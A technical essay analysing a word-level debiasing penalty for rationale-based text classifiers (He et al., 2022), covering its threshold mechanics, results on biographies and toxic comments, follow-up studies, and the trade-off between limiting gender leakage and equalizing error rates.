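|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| he | 0.95 | 2.996 | 0.20 | 0.223 | 2.526 | 0.916 |
| congressman | 0.80 | 1.609 | 0.90 | 2.303 | 3.219 | 0 |
| singing | 0.30 | 0.357 | 0.60 | 0.916 | 0 | 0 |

At the lower threshold, the penalty for "congressman" is 2.303 + (1.609 − 0.693) = 3.219. For "he" it is 0.223 + (2.996 − 0.693) = 2.526. "Singing" has a bias energy below 0.693, so its penalty is zero. If both occurrences of "he" have the same probabilities, the sentence's total penalty is 8.270, which the program multiplies by γ.

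At the higher threshold, "congressman" is not penalized, because its bias energy of 1.609 is now below A. "He" is still above the threshold, so its penalty shrinks but does not disappear. This is the outcome He and colleagues want for this sentence, since the task model can use "congressman" freely but is still penalized for using "he". It happens because the bias model scores "he" as more gendered than "congressman". The comparison with A does not depend on whether the task needs a word.

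### What A and γ each do

The paper doesn't analyze how the penalty acts during training, but much of this follows from the published formula. The bias model is frozen, so e_b is fixed for each word in each text, and A is fixed too. The part in brackets, e_b − A, is therefore constant while the task model trains and contributes no gradient. For a word above the threshold, only γ × e_t affects what the model learns.

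γ alone sets how hard training pushes penalized words out of the rationale, and A only determines which words are penalized. Among penalized words, those with more bias don't get a stronger push, although the formula may suggest otherwise. In the example, raising A from 0.693 to 2.303 reduces D for "he" from 2.526 to 0.916, but the push on "he" stays the same.

The penalty also jumps at the threshold. For a word with a task probability of 0.9, raising the bias probability from 0.499 to 0.501 raises the bias energy only from 0.691 to 0.695, but it raises D from 0 to 2.305. The word then gets the full penalty, with the same γ as "he". Because the bias model computes a new probability in every context, the same word can fall below the threshold in one biography and above it in another.

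A product, e_t × (e_b − A), would behave the way the sum appears to, starting from zero at the threshold and growing with the word's bias. At A = 0.693, the multiplier (e_b − A) would be 0.916 for "congressman" and 2.303 for "he", so the more gendered word would get the stronger push.

The push also depends on how much the task model already relies on the word. Writing p for p_t, the derivative of γ × e_t is

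γ / (1 − p)

which is 1.25γ at p = 0.2, 10γ at p = 0.9 and 100γ at p = 0.99. Training thus pushes eight times as hard on the selection probability of "congressman" as on that of "he", although "he" is more gendered. How much of this reaches the network's parameters depends on how the extractor produces p. If p came from an ordinary sigmoid function of a score, the derivative with respect to that score would be γ × p. That is 0.9γ for "congressman" and 0.2γ for "he", still larger for the more useful word but no longer explosive.

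He and colleagues chose energies over plain probabilities because the probabilities gave unstable results. They suspect the cause is that the two probabilities are not independent and cannot simply be added. Another possible reason is that the gradient of a penalty proportional to p would push equally hard at every value of p, while the energy penalty pushes harder as the selection of a gendered word nears certainty.

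### How the task can outbid the penalty

The threshold does not implement the principle of minimal use. That happens, if at all, in the competition between the task loss and γ, which a simplified case makes visible. Suppose that the task model either reads a word or doesn't, that nothing else changes, and that the sparsity term plays no part. Let Δ be the amount by which the task loss rises when the word is missing. For a word above the threshold, the expected loss is, apart from constants,

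−Δ × p − γ × log(1 − p)

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best selection probability:

p = 1 − γ/Δ if Δ is greater than γ, and p = 0 otherwise

Suppose the classifier gives the correct profession a probability of 0.9 with "congressman" in the input and 0.1 without it. Then Δ = log(0.9/0.1) = 2.197. The best selection probability for "congressman" is 0.77 at γ = 0.5, 0.54 at γ = 1, and zero above γ = 2.197. Now suppose that removing "professor" from the sentence about Stephen only lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.9 to 0.85, because "NYU" and "teaches" remain. Then Δ is 0.057, and the best selection probability for "professor" is zero at any γ above that value.

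Both principles follow from this calculation. Sensitive words that contribute little disappear, and those the task depends on survive at a reduced probability. But the choice of γ determines which words count as necessary. A developer who chooses γ = 3 has decided that the profession classifier does not need "congressman", regardless of what A allows for other words. The reduction is also cruder than the phrase "minimal amount" suggests. If the final model keeps a word whenever p exceeds one half, it uses "congressman" in full at γ = 1 and not at all at γ = 1.2. Bastings and colleagues' extractor can make the reduction more gradual by passing on a scaled-down word vector, but a neural network may still recover gender from it.

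### The two ends of the threshold

When A is infinite, no bias energy can exceed it, so every D(i) is zero and the task model trains as an ordinary rationale model without debiasing. Any A above the highest bias energy in the data has the same effect.

At A = 0, nearly every word is penalized, since the bias model gives almost any word some chance of selection. The push is the same for each word, γ / (1 − p), so the bias model no longer influences training and the debiasing term becomes one more sparsity penalty. He and colleagues note that this affects neutral and biased words alike and harms performance. They also write that setting the threshold to its minimum removes all biased words and so prohibits the use of any sensitive information, but the formula doesn't support that. At γ = 0.5, "congressman" still survives with the same probability as before, 0.77, while "singing" is now penalized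 too. Only a γ large enough to outweigh every word's usefulness would remove the gendered words, and it would also remove the neutral ones.

The strictest setting of A therefore still allows some leakage. The method is meant to make the model rely on "teaches" rather than "professor", but this setting removes the training incentive to do so. The threshold works only at intermediate values, where it separates gendered words from neutral ones.

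Where that middle lies depends on the bias model. He and colleagues trained theirs with a selection rate of 0.5, so it could select up to half of the words. They report that the choice of rate does not matter, because changing it shifts all the bias probabilities and one can adjust A to compensate. For the same reason, a given threshold A, such as 0.693, may be strict with a bias model that selects half of each text and lenient with one that selects a tenth.

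### A constraint in name only

He et al. call D(i) a "debiasing constraint", but it is a penalty because it enters the loss with a fixed weight, γ. Training can allow any amount of D if the task loss falls enough to offset it.

Bastings and colleagues show the difference with the length of a rationale. Earlier extractors added the number of selected words to the loss with a fixed weight, and developers could only find out afterwards how much text the model would select. Bastings and colleagues instead state a target rate r and let the weight change during training:

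maximize over λ, minimize over the model: task loss + λ × (selected share − r)

If the model selects more than the target, λ rises, which increases the penalty on long rationales; if it selects less, λ falls. He and colleagues adopt the idea of a selection rate and set it to 0.7 for the task model. They therefore specify how much of a text the task model should use, but not how much gender information the selected words may contain.

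Limiting the sum of D(i) would not fix this, because the sum does not measure how much gendered text the task model uses. In the congressman sentence at A = 0.693, the constant parts alone add up to 5.52, so the sum would still be 5.52 if the task model selected no words. A real constraint would need to limit a different quantity, such as the share of gendered words in the task rationale or the score of a gender probe on it.

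### Words the bias model misses

The method can only penalize words that the bias model identifies, and a good gender rationale need not contain every gendered word. In the congressman sentence, "he" is enough to predict gender, so a bias model that learns to select few words may leave out "congressman". That word then gets a low bias energy and enters the task rationale without any penalty, even though it reveals gender. Allowing the bias model to select up to half of the text presumably reduces this problem.

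He and colleagues checked their bias model by comparing how well gender could be predicted from the bias rationale and from the full text. Accuracy was the same for both, at 98% on the biographies and 87% on the toxic comments. This is good evidence that the selected words suffice to predict gender. Finding out whether the other words still reveal it would require training a probe on them.

Weak clues can also add up, and a tolerance for single words does not limit their total. Suppose each of five words is 1.5 times as common in women's biographies as in men's, independently of the others. Each word might stay below the threshold, but if the groups are equal in size, a biography containing all five is 7.6 times as likely to be a woman's as a man's, which is a probability of 88%. De-Arteaga and colleagues found many such weakly gendered words in the biographies.

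The frozen model can also give a word the wrong bias score, and task training cannot correct the error. Majumder and colleagues say, for example, that in a biography of the fashion model Angela Lindvall, the word "model" should have scored lower and her name higher. They concede that the 2022 technique "is not perfect" and let users correct such scores at prediction time.

### What counts as needed

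The method is easiest to defend where a word names the label, as "congressman" does, and harder to defend for toxicity. In one comment described by He and colleagues, "mother" entered the task rationale because many insults contain the word, although here it referred to mothers of babies killed at bus stops. The word predicts gender but does not make this comment toxic, and their method dropped it. Another comment called women "ugly bimbos", and the method kept the phrase, which is gendered but is also the insult.

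A third comment complained about countries that take in only "homosexuals, families and orphans" as refugees and ended with a remark about a slip of the lip. Before debiasing, the model relied on both "lip", which it associated with lipstick, and "homosexuals". The method dropped "lip" and kept "homosexuals". He et al. consider keeping the word fair because it regularly appears in homophobic comments and is therefore a strong sign of toxicity.

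This is the weakest part of their case. A word's frequent appearance in toxic comments is a fact about the dataset, and Borkan and colleagues describe exactly this association as unintended bias. A person who writes "homosexuals" in a harmless comment would be more likely to have it flagged. The algorithm cannot distinguish this from the congressman case, because the word lowers the task loss in both and training can respond only to a large Δ. It therefore treats a word as "needed for the task" whenever the word is predictive in the training data.

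Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues instead use a fixed vocabulary of words that refer to race, gender and religion. They exclude texts with slurs, because slurs can reasonably count as direct evidence of toxicity. They then replace a word for one group with a word for another and measure how much the prediction changes. For "homosexuals", this test would show bias if the classifier rated the comment less toxic after the word was replaced. They also found that explanations can serve as supervision for reducing bias during training. A fixed vocabulary is less flexible than a bias model and would miss "lip", but someone has decided in advance which words may count as evidence, and others can inspect and dispute that decision.

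### When the text offers no neutral word

He and colleagues acknowledge a limitation that no choice of A or γ removes. Their method can shift the task model's reliance from a biased word to a neutral one already in the text, but it cannot add a neutral word. The congressman sentence, for example, contains no neutral alternative such as "member of Congress", so the task model must either rely on the gendered word or probably make an error.

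He and colleagues propose involving people in such cases. The system would allow the biased word, notify the user at once, and ask for a revision before the text is used in public. This suits someone still drafting a comment, but it is less useful to a recruiter who wants to classify thousands of biographies, because the recruiter can't ask each author for a different word. Someone could rewrite the biographies automatically before classification, but He and colleagues observe that neutralizing a text without changing its meaning is often hard.

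## What happened when the word-level threshold was tightened

He et al. (2022) tested their method on predicting professions from biographies and detecting toxic comments, with gender as the sensitive attribute. In their main results, the method greatly reduced gender information with almost no loss in task performance. For toxicity, they also tried three values of the threshold A, and tightening it from the value used for the main result made the classifier clearly worse at its task.

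### Set-up and main results

The profession task used 255,710 biographies for training, 39,369 for validation and 98,344 for testing. The toxicity task used 125,071 Jigsaw comments that mention a gender, with 80% for training and 10% each for validation and testing. The biographies have two gender labels and the comments have four (female, male, transgender and other). The LSTMs had 150 hidden units. The debiased models selected about 65% of the words in biographies and 63% in comments, below the 70% target.

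He et al. measured performance by accuracy for professions and by F1 for toxicity, where one label is much more common than the other. To measure bias, they trained a gender classifier in advance and recorded its F1 score after debiasing, so a lower score means less bias. For professions, they also reported the root mean square of the true-positive-rate gaps.

They compared their method with adversarial training, INLP and a method that removes gender from the word vectors. They also tried two variants of their method. One computes the penalty from selection probabilities instead of energies. The other, reranking, adds no penalty during training and selects the least gendered words at prediction time.

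| Method | Profession accuracy | Gender F1, biographies | True-positive-rate gap | Toxicity F1 | Gender F1, comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text, no debiasing | 0.813 | 0.984 | 0.184 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Energy penalty | 0.796 | 0.375 | 0.054 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Probability penalty | 0.73 | 0.50 | – | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| Reranking | 0.70 | 0.45 | – | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| INLP | 0.752 | – | 0.095 | – | – |
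| Adversarial training | 0.361 | 0.358 | 0.057 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| Debiased word vectors | 0.236 | 0.914 | 0.179 | 0.49 | 0.30 |

The energy penalty lowered profession accuracy by 1.7 points and left toxicity F1 unchanged to two decimal places. Selecting words without the penalty barely changed gender F1, so the penalty caused nearly all of the drop in gender F1.

The probability variant is the fairest comparison in the table because it selected almost exactly the same share of words. It did worse on both tasks. Reranking kept only about 35% of the words, so it may have lost accuracy simply because less text remained.

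He et al. also checked whether each prediction actually depended on the selected words. One of their measures, comprehensiveness, is the drop in the model's confidence when those words are deleted. It was 0.52 for professions but 0.00 for toxicity. The toxicity classifier was apparently just as confident without the words it had selected, so they explain its predictions poorly.

A third experiment applied the method to text generation with GPT-2, using race as the sensitive attribute. A race classifier's accuracy was 0.62 both with and without the method.

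### The nine runs

The threshold sweep covers only toxicity and combines three thresholds with three target shares of words. The penalty begins when a word's bias probability reaches the threshold A, so a smaller A penalizes more words.

| Target share of words | a | A | Toxicity F1 | Gender F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.3 | 0.357 | 0.6417 | 0.2837 |
| 70% | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.6522 | 0.3115 |
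| 70% | 0.7 | 1.204 | 0.7255 | 0.3723 |
| 50% | 0.3 | 0.357 | 0.6459 | 0.2103 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.6192 | 0.2026 |
| 50% | 0.7 | 1.204 | 0.6205 | 0.2219 |
| 30% | 0.3 | 0.357 | 0.4634 | 0.1826 |
| 30% | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.4633 | 0.1751 |
| 30% | 0.7 | 1.204 | 0.4632 | 0.1803 |

At 70%, tightening the threshold lowered both toxicity F1 and gender F1, as expected. From the loosest value to the tightest, toxicity F1 fell by 0.084 and gender F1 by 0.089. The model without a penalty, which is equivalent to an infinite A, gives a fourth point on this curve, with F1 scores of 0.73 for toxicity and 0.55 for gender. Going from there to A = 1.204 lowered gender F1 by about 0.18 with almost no loss of toxicity F1. The next step, to A = 0.693, lowered gender F1 by another 0.06 and toxicity F1 by 0.07.

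This pattern fits the idea behind the method, which is that the penalty first removes gendered words the classifier doesn't need and then starts to remove words it does need. The last step, to A = 0.357, fits less well, because gender F1 fell by 0.028 while toxicity F1 fell by only 0.011.

The main toxicity result in the first table, a toxicity F1 of 0.73 and a gender F1 of 0.37, matches the run at 70% with the loosest threshold (0.7255 and 0.3723). He and colleagues write that debiasing usually works better with A around −log(1 − 0.5), and that value does give the lowest gender F1 at the two smaller shares. At 70%, however, it lowers toxicity F1 from 0.73 to 0.65, so using it for the main result would have contradicted their claim of debiasing without a loss. The probability variant also scores 0.65. He and colleagues don't describe how they tuned that variant, so its lower toxicity score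 could be partly due to the threshold they chose.

At 50% there is no steady trend. The tightest threshold gives the highest toxicity F1 and a lower gender F1 than the loosest threshold, so it is the better choice of the two on both scores.

The tightest threshold at 50% also gives higher toxicity F1 and lower gender F1 than the tightest at 70%. Compared with the recommended threshold at 70%, it lowers toxicity F1 by 0.006 and gender F1 by a further 0.10. In these runs, a developer who wanted less gender information than the main result allows would have done better to select a smaller share of words, with or without tightening A, than to tighten A alone. He and colleagues say that the share matters much more to toxicity performance than A does, which is right for the table as a whole, but the 0.084 drop at 70% is too large to ignore.

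At 30%, A makes almost no difference, and toxicity F1 varies by only 0.0002, possibly because the classifier had stopped working. If F1 is an average over the two labels, a classifier that calls every comment harmless scores 0.463 when 13.8% of comments are toxic. The gender scores of about 0.18 could have a similar cause. A classifier that always gives the most common of four gender labels has an average F1 of 0.18 if 56% of comments have that label. This is a guess, because He and colleagues report neither the label shares nor how they averaged F1, but it would explain why the scores barely change with A. It would also fit the adversarial baseline's toxicity F1, which was 0.46.

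### What the gender classifier measured

Gender F1 would be more convincing if He and colleagues had trained a new probe on the selected words. They used a gender classifier trained beforehand on text that included "he" and "she", so it probably did not learn to use subtler clues. If the task model drops the pronouns, this classifier may fail even if the remaining words still reveal gender.

Shorter input alone doesn't explain the drop, because the same measure stayed at 0.98 on the words selected without a penalty. Those words presumably still included the pronouns. But when De-Arteaga and colleagues trained new classifiers on text without pronouns, the classifiers still predicted gender well above chance. A new probe trained on the debiased biographies might do about as well.

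The gender classifier's F1 score of 0.375 also looks odd. On the biographies, a coin flip gives about 0.50 if the score is averaged over the two genders, and always answering "male" gives about 0.35. A score of 0.375 suggests that the classifier gave nearly everyone the same label or was wrong more often than right. If it gave nearly everyone the same label, there may be no gender information left, or the classifier may not work on this kind of text. If it was mostly wrong, reversing its answers would reveal gender.

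The chance level for gender F1 is different for the comments than for the biographies. If it is close to the 0.18 seen in the 30% rows, the comments' F1 of 0.37 may be well above chance, even though it is almost the same as the biographies' 0.375. In that case, about half of the excess over chance remained after debiasing.

The true-positive-rate gap is better evidence because it is calculated from the profession predictions and the known gender labels, without a gender classifier. The debiased model's gap is small, at 0.054, but the starting value of 0.184 is less certain. Ravfogel and colleagues reported exactly that gap for BERT before applying INLP, and the same gap for a classifier based on another set of word vectors. The match may be a coincidence. But if He and colleagues took the figure from that paper, the fall from 0.184 to 0.054 compares two different models and doesn't measure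 the penalty's effect on their LSTM.

The INLP row appears to be copied from the published BERT results, since its accuracy and gap match them exactly. Comparisons with this row therefore reflect differences in encoder as well as debiasing method. He and colleagues left out INLP's gender F1, saying its code was unavailable, though Ravfogel and colleagues' paper links to public code.

### The weak baselines

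About 30% of the biographies in the full dataset belong to professors, so a classifier that labeled every biography "professor" would be about 30% accurate. The adversarial baseline, at 36.1%, is only slightly more accurate than that, and the baseline with debiased word vectors, at 23.6%, is less accurate. The adversarial model's low accuracy also makes its small true-positive-rate gap less impressive. Labeling everyone "professor" would produce no gap at all, because the true-positive rate in both groups would be 100% for professors and zero for every other occupation.

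He et al. conclude that adversarial training removes too much and leaves little room for control, but other published runs don't support this as a general statement. Shen et al. trained a classifier on BERT vectors of the same biographies against three adversaries. Its accuracy averaged 79.7% over ten runs, compared with 82.2% without debiasing. The adversaries removed a good deal of the gender information, lowering a linear probe's accuracy for gender from 99.2% to 71.4%, but the true-positive-rate gap stayed at about 17 points.

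In *Conditional Supervised Contrastive Learning for Fair Text Classification*, Chi, Chang and colleagues (2022) trained BERT against adversaries with five random seeds. They found the results unstable and consistently worse than those of INLP or their own method, especially on biographies. Majumder and colleagues again report low accuracy, 36.7%, for an adversarial baseline.

The same group of researchers reported both low figures, neither with a search over settings. The most likely cause is that the adversary was weighted too heavily, as in Elazar and Goldberg's run at λ = 5. The comparison shows that the word-level penalty beats a badly tuned adversary, which is a much weaker result than the one in the table.

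### One task and one run

He and colleagues varied the threshold A only for toxicity, so their results don't show how quickly profession accuracy falls as the threshold tightens. Profession classification is the task for which the congressman example is the strongest argument. They also don't report the value of the penalty weight γ.

The sweep's figures come with no spread over random seeds. Differences of 0.01 or 0.02, such as those between the gender scores at 50%, could easily change in a second run. In Shen and colleagues' ten adversarial runs on biographies, the probe's accuracy had a spread of 7.4 points around its average. The 0.073 drop in toxicity F1 between the two looser thresholds at 70% is harder to attribute to chance, but that comparison also needs repeating.

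### Later tests of related methods

In the closest follow-up, a user study by Majumder and colleagues, ten people worked through 500 biographies and told the system in ordinary language which words it had wrongly scored as gendered or neutral. When they had to leave the predicted profession unchanged, gender F1 fell from 0.38 to 0.30. When they could also change the profession, accuracy rose from 80.1% to 85.2% and gender F1 fell to 0.33.

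The gain in accuracy amounts to about 25 biographies. The participants could read each biography and correct predictions that seemed wrong, so some of the gain probably reflects their own judgment about the profession. The study also measured bias with a ready-made gender detector, so the doubts about the original measure remain.

Other researchers have tested parts of the approach without the threshold. In *On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability*, Brandl, Bugliarello and Chalkidis (2023) examined whether models are fairer when they predict only from selected words. They used 10,000 biographies from five medical professions and RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT. The model that read the full text had an F1 of 88.1, averaged over professions, with a gap of 2.0 points between men and women. Three kinds of rationale model, which predict from selected words, scored between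 85.3 and 86.4. The gender gap grew to about 3 points in two of them and shrank to 1.7 in the third, where performance fell for both groups. Selecting words does not by itself make a model fairer, so any fairness benefit in He and colleagues' method has to come from the penalty.

Brandl and colleagues also tried the bluntest word-level method, which replaces gendered pronouns, titles and names with neutral ones. They trained new gender probes on biographies from other professions, which avoids the weakness of a classifier trained in advance. Probe accuracy fell from 93.2% to 65.4%, by far the lowest of the methods they probed, but the difference in F1 between men and women rose from 2.0 to 4.2 points.

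The same replacement worked very well on deliberately skewed training data, in which every nurse and psychologist was a woman and every surgeon, dentist and physician was a man. The ordinary model trained on these data failed to recognize any male nurses. With neutral words, its F1 rose to 61.5 for male nurses and from 14.8 to 69.1 for female surgeons, while the other methods had far lower scores. Removing gendered words seems to help most when the training data make gender a nearly perfect shortcut. With milder skew, it can greatly reduce leakage without making the errors more equal.

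Another approach is to have people decide which words should count. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) trains a model's attention, the weights it gives to different words, to match the words that human annotators marked as grounds for their decision. The aim is to make the classifier easier to explain and fairer. This would answer one objection to He and colleagues' method, that it treats any predictive word as needed for the task.

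Evidence from a related model suggests that human rationales may not improve fairness much on their own. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) combines them with an adversary and tests each part separately. Training on human rationales made the model's explanations more like people's but changed the disparities between groups only slightly. The adversary accounted for most of the reduction in differences in explanation quality between groups, and the combination performed best overall.

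The most direct recent test of penalizing sensitive words comes from Wang and colleagues, in their 2025 study of hate speech classifiers. Their loss is

task loss + α × (average reliance on sensitive words)

where an explanation method estimates the reliance. There is no tolerance threshold, so every word on their list of sensitive words adds to the penalty in proportion to how much the model relies on it. They tried values of α from 0.01 to 100 for most explanation methods and chose the one with the best balance of accuracy and fairness on validation data. The results are averages over three runs.

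The penalty consistently reduced the difference between groups in how often the classifier missed toxic comments, usually with little or no loss of accuracy. With one explanation method, integrated gradients, this difference fell from 8.9 to 2.1 points for comments that mention Black or white people, while accuracy fell from 79.0% to 78.0%. But the penalty didn't improve every measure of fairness. When α was chosen to equalize accuracy between groups, the difference in accuracy grew from 1.6 to 3.3 points, and when it was chosen to equalize false alarms, the difference in false alarms grew from 1.0 to 3.3 points.

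Another word-level method in the same study shows the problem more clearly. Wang and colleagues added copies of the training comments with the group words swapped, which teaches the model to ignore the group a comment mentions. For race, the average change in a prediction when the group word changes fell from 3.17 to 0.50 points, but the difference in missed toxic comments rose from 10.0 to 18.5 points.

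Wang and colleagues repeated the gender experiments with only a handful of pronouns on the list, while still measuring fairness with 222 words for each gender. The penalty worked about as well as with the full list. This is encouraging for He and colleagues' approach, whose bias model may overlook some gendered words. It doesn't rule out leakage through words on neither list, because Wang and colleagues' tests swap only words that refer directly to a group.

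They also tried to use the explanations to choose the fairest of several trained models, but a model that appeared to rely less on sensitive words was not reliably fairer than the others. Swapping the groups mentioned in a few hundred validation comments and measuring how much the predictions changed worked better than any of the explanation methods, and often took less compute.

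## Whether to limit leakage or unequal error rates

If relying less on sensitive words does not reliably make a classifier fairer, a developer can try to limit unfairness directly by defining D in the training objective as the gap in error rates between groups. This objective allows the representation to reveal gender or race completely, as long as the classifier makes mistakes equally often for each group.

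### The case for limiting errors

When a recruiter's classifier fails to recognize a woman's biography as a surgeon's, she loses a chance at a job, whether or not a probe could predict her gender from the classifier's internal vectors. If the classifier identifies 80% of male surgeons and 60% of female ones, lowering the probe's score helps her only if it also narrows that gap.

Removing the attribute can even cause errors. Suppose a phrase is friendly in one dialect and hostile in another. A sentiment classifier has to tell the dialects apart to get the phrase right in both.

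Errors can also be unequal for reasons unrelated to how a model encodes a group. Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023), in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, give the example of people with dyslexia. Because their spelling varies more, a classifier may do worse on their texts even if the training data include them in proportion, and hiding who has dyslexia would not fix this.

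Cabello and her co-authors want researchers to target performance gaps directly, and they support this with a thought experiment. Four groups, from the north, east, west and south, express sentiment with single words. Each group uses four words equally often: a positive one, a neutral one, a negative one that all groups share, and the name of another group as an insult. Southerners, for example, use "northern" as an insult. A classifier trained on enough of this data gets every group's messages right, although it associates every group's name with negative sentiment. If a developer removes that association for "northern", the classifier does no better on messages from northerners, who never use the word, but it loses its evidence for a quarter of the messages from southerners, which creates a gap in accuracy between groups.

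Cabello and colleagues also looked for a connection in 13 real language models. They measured how strongly each model associated "he" and "she" with 60 occupations, and how often its guess for a missing word in a sentence matched the guesses of men and of women. The two kinds of score were uncorrelated. RoBERTa-base, for instance, was among the most biased models on one measure of association, but among those whose guesses matched men's and women's most equally. This is weak evidence, because they report only the sign of each correlation, and the rate at which the models' first guesses matched people's differed between men and women by at most 1.63 points. Word associations also differ from leakage, which is whether a representation reveals a particular person's group.

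### What a limit on errors leaves out

Equal error rates do not address privacy or the reuse of a representation on other tasks, two of the concerns behind full removal. They also require choosing which gap to limit. The true-positive-rate gap covers only texts that belong to the class. A toxicity classifier could catch the same share of toxic comments about every group and still wrongly flag a much larger share of harmless comments about gay people than about other groups. Adding a limit on false alarms would fix this case, but other harms would remain. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that most of the models it tested rated women as more qualified and hirable than men but recommended lower pay for them. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) tested 29 models on 177 occupations and found that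 they favored female and Black candidates but penalized disabled ones, so a developer who checked only race and gender would have missed the penalty for disability.

A classifier can also close a gap while making useless decisions. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) asked Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, to decide on university applications. When one of their prompts added a sentence rejecting affirmative action, the model turned down every applicant. Its racial bias score was therefore zero, the best possible.

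Error rates also depend on which labels are treated as correct. *Exploring How Fair Model Representations Relate to Fair Recommendations* (Vassøy, Kille and Langseth, 2026) observes that the choice between definitions of fairness often depends on whether one believes the data is accurate or biased. Suppose an employer holds women to a higher standard than men when rating who is a good manager. A classifier can reproduce those ratings equally well for both groups, and so satisfy equal opportunity, while still holding women to the higher standard.

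Finally, information that has no visible effect on decisions may still be able to change them. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave a larger model, Gemma-3 12B, 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name suggested a Black or a white applicant. The model approved both groups at the same rate, yet the average difference between its internal vectors for the two groups grew from layer to layer. The researchers then shifted the vectors in the middle layers by 5 to 40 times this difference. Shifting them in one direction reversed nearly all decisions, while shifting them in the other changed few. Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that testing outputs alone is not enough. But these shifts were far larger than any a change of name produces, so the reversals show that race can change the model's decisions, not that it would do so for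 ordinary applications.

### What zero leakage implies

Elazar and Goldberg claim that zero leakage also equalizes error rates on balanced data. Their proof assumes that the two groups are the same size and that half of each group belongs to the class. If the claim were true, nobody would have to choose between limiting leakage and equalizing error rates.

Its first step, from zero leakage to demographic parity, is correct but depends on the groups being equal in size. Suppose instead that 700 of 1,000 texts are by men, and that the representation is a single yes-or-no feature. Of the 500 texts with the feature, 400 are by men, and of the 500 without it, 300 are. A probe does best by answering "man" every time, which is right for 70% of texts, the chance level. Yet a classifier that gives its label to exactly the texts with the feature gives it to 57% of men's texts and 33% of women's, a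 demographic parity gap of 24 points. Parity is guaranteed only when the representation is fully independent of gender, and on unbalanced data a probe's accuracy can be at chance even when it is not.

The second step, from parity to equal error rates, is the one that fails. When half of each group belongs to the class, the share of a group that gets the label is the average of its true-positive rate and its false-positive rate. Parity therefore gives

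TPR(a) + FPR(a) = TPR(b) + FPR(b)

where TPR and FPR are the two rates and a and b the two groups. This makes only the sums equal, so a gap in true positives can remain if an opposite gap in false positives cancels it.

The invented counts below describe two classifiers. Classifier A leaks a lot about the sensitive attribute but has no true-positive-rate gap, while classifier B satisfies demographic parity but has a large gap.

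| | A: women | A: men | B: women | B: men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Belong to the class | 20 | 80 | 50 | 50 |
| Belong to it and get the label | 18 | 72 | 45 | 25 |
| Don't belong but get the label | 8 | 2 | 5 | 25 |
| Share of the group that gets the label | 26% | 74% | 50% | 50% |
| True-positive rate | 90% | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| False-positive rate | 10% | 10% | 10% | 50% |

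A probe given only classifier A's labels can predict gender with 74% accuracy by assigning "man" to everyone with the label and "woman" to everyone else. Classifier B's labels reveal nothing about gender, and its data are balanced as the proof requires. Its true-positive-rate gap is still 40 points, because it classifies 90% of women correctly but only half of men.

Classifier A leaks because men belong to the class four times as often as women. Whenever two groups have the same true-positive rate and the same false-positive rate,

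demographic parity gap = (difference in how common the class is) × (TPR − FPR)

which for classifier A is 0.6 × 0.8, or 48 points. The product is zero only if the class is equally common in both groups, or if the classifier gives the label to members and non-members equally often and is therefore useless. For surgeons, who are mostly men in the biographies, a useful classifier can't have both zero leakage and equal error rates of both kinds. A developer has to choose.

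Zero leakage within each class would be enough to equalize error rates. If no probe can distinguish female surgeons' vectors from male surgeons', and the same is true in every other profession, then no classifier that uses these vectors can have different error rates for men and women in the same profession. Across all professions, a probe could still predict gender from the vectors to the extent that profession predicts it.

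Low leakage limits the parity gap. With groups of equal size, a probe that uses only the predicted label has an accuracy of 50% plus half the parity gap. If the best possible probe is 55% accurate, the parity gap therefore cannot exceed 10 points. The same limit does not apply to the true-positive-rate gap, as classifier B shows.

### Eight methods on the same texts

Experiments can show how often a classifier has low leakage but unequal error rates, or the reverse. *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?* (Shen, Han and colleagues, 2022) compares eight ways of training a classifier on the dialect tweets and on the biographies. Each classifier is a small network trained on frozen vectors from DeepMoji or BERT, and a neural probe trained on its last hidden layer measures leakage. The gap below is the root mean square of the true-positive-rate gaps, in percentage points, and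 every figure is an average over five runs.

| Method | Tweets: accuracy | Gap | Leakage | Biographies: accuracy | Gap | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 72.3% | 38.8 | 87.9% | 82.3% | 14.9 | 98.0% |
| INLP | 73.3% | 14.4 | 86.7% | 82.3% | 11.4 | 97.6% |
| Three adversaries | 75.6% | 9.6 | 78.8% | 81.9% | 9.4 | 88.6% |
| Resampling | 75.1% | 9.4 | 88.4% | 82.2% | 10.5 | 98.0% |
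| Reweighting | 75.2% | 9.9 | 85.7% | 81.7% | 11.6 | 97.2% |
| Group label as input | 76.2% | 9.9 | 100% | 83.7% | 9.6 | 100% |
| Contrastive, all texts | 75.8% | 11.9 | 54.2% | 82.1% | 15.7 | 76.3% |
| Contrastive, within classes | 74.1% | 15.9 | 80.1% | 81.8% | 14.8 | 84.9% |

Resampling and reweighting aim to equalize performance between groups by changing how much each training text counts. The researchers' own contrastive methods pull together the vectors of texts with the same task label. They also use the same kind of loss with a minus sign to mix the vectors of different groups, either across all texts or within each class.

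The best evidence for limiting unequal error rates rather than leakage comes from the method that receives the group label as input. It leaks the label completely by design, yet it has the highest accuracy on both datasets and comes within half a point of the smallest gap between groups on each. Training on balanced data keeps it from using the group label as a shortcut. However, someone must supply each person's race or gender to get a prediction, so the method won't work for anyone who wants decisions to ignore those characteristics.

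On the biographies, the contrastive method with the least leakage had the largest gap, slightly larger than with no debiasing. Shen and colleagues suspect that the contrastive loss works poorly with 28 professions. In a test on smaller sets, it gave one of the best balances of accuracy and fairness with two professions and the worst with eight. The large gap may therefore be due to this method rather than to the aim of reducing leakage. The adversaries reduced both leakage and the gap on both datasets.

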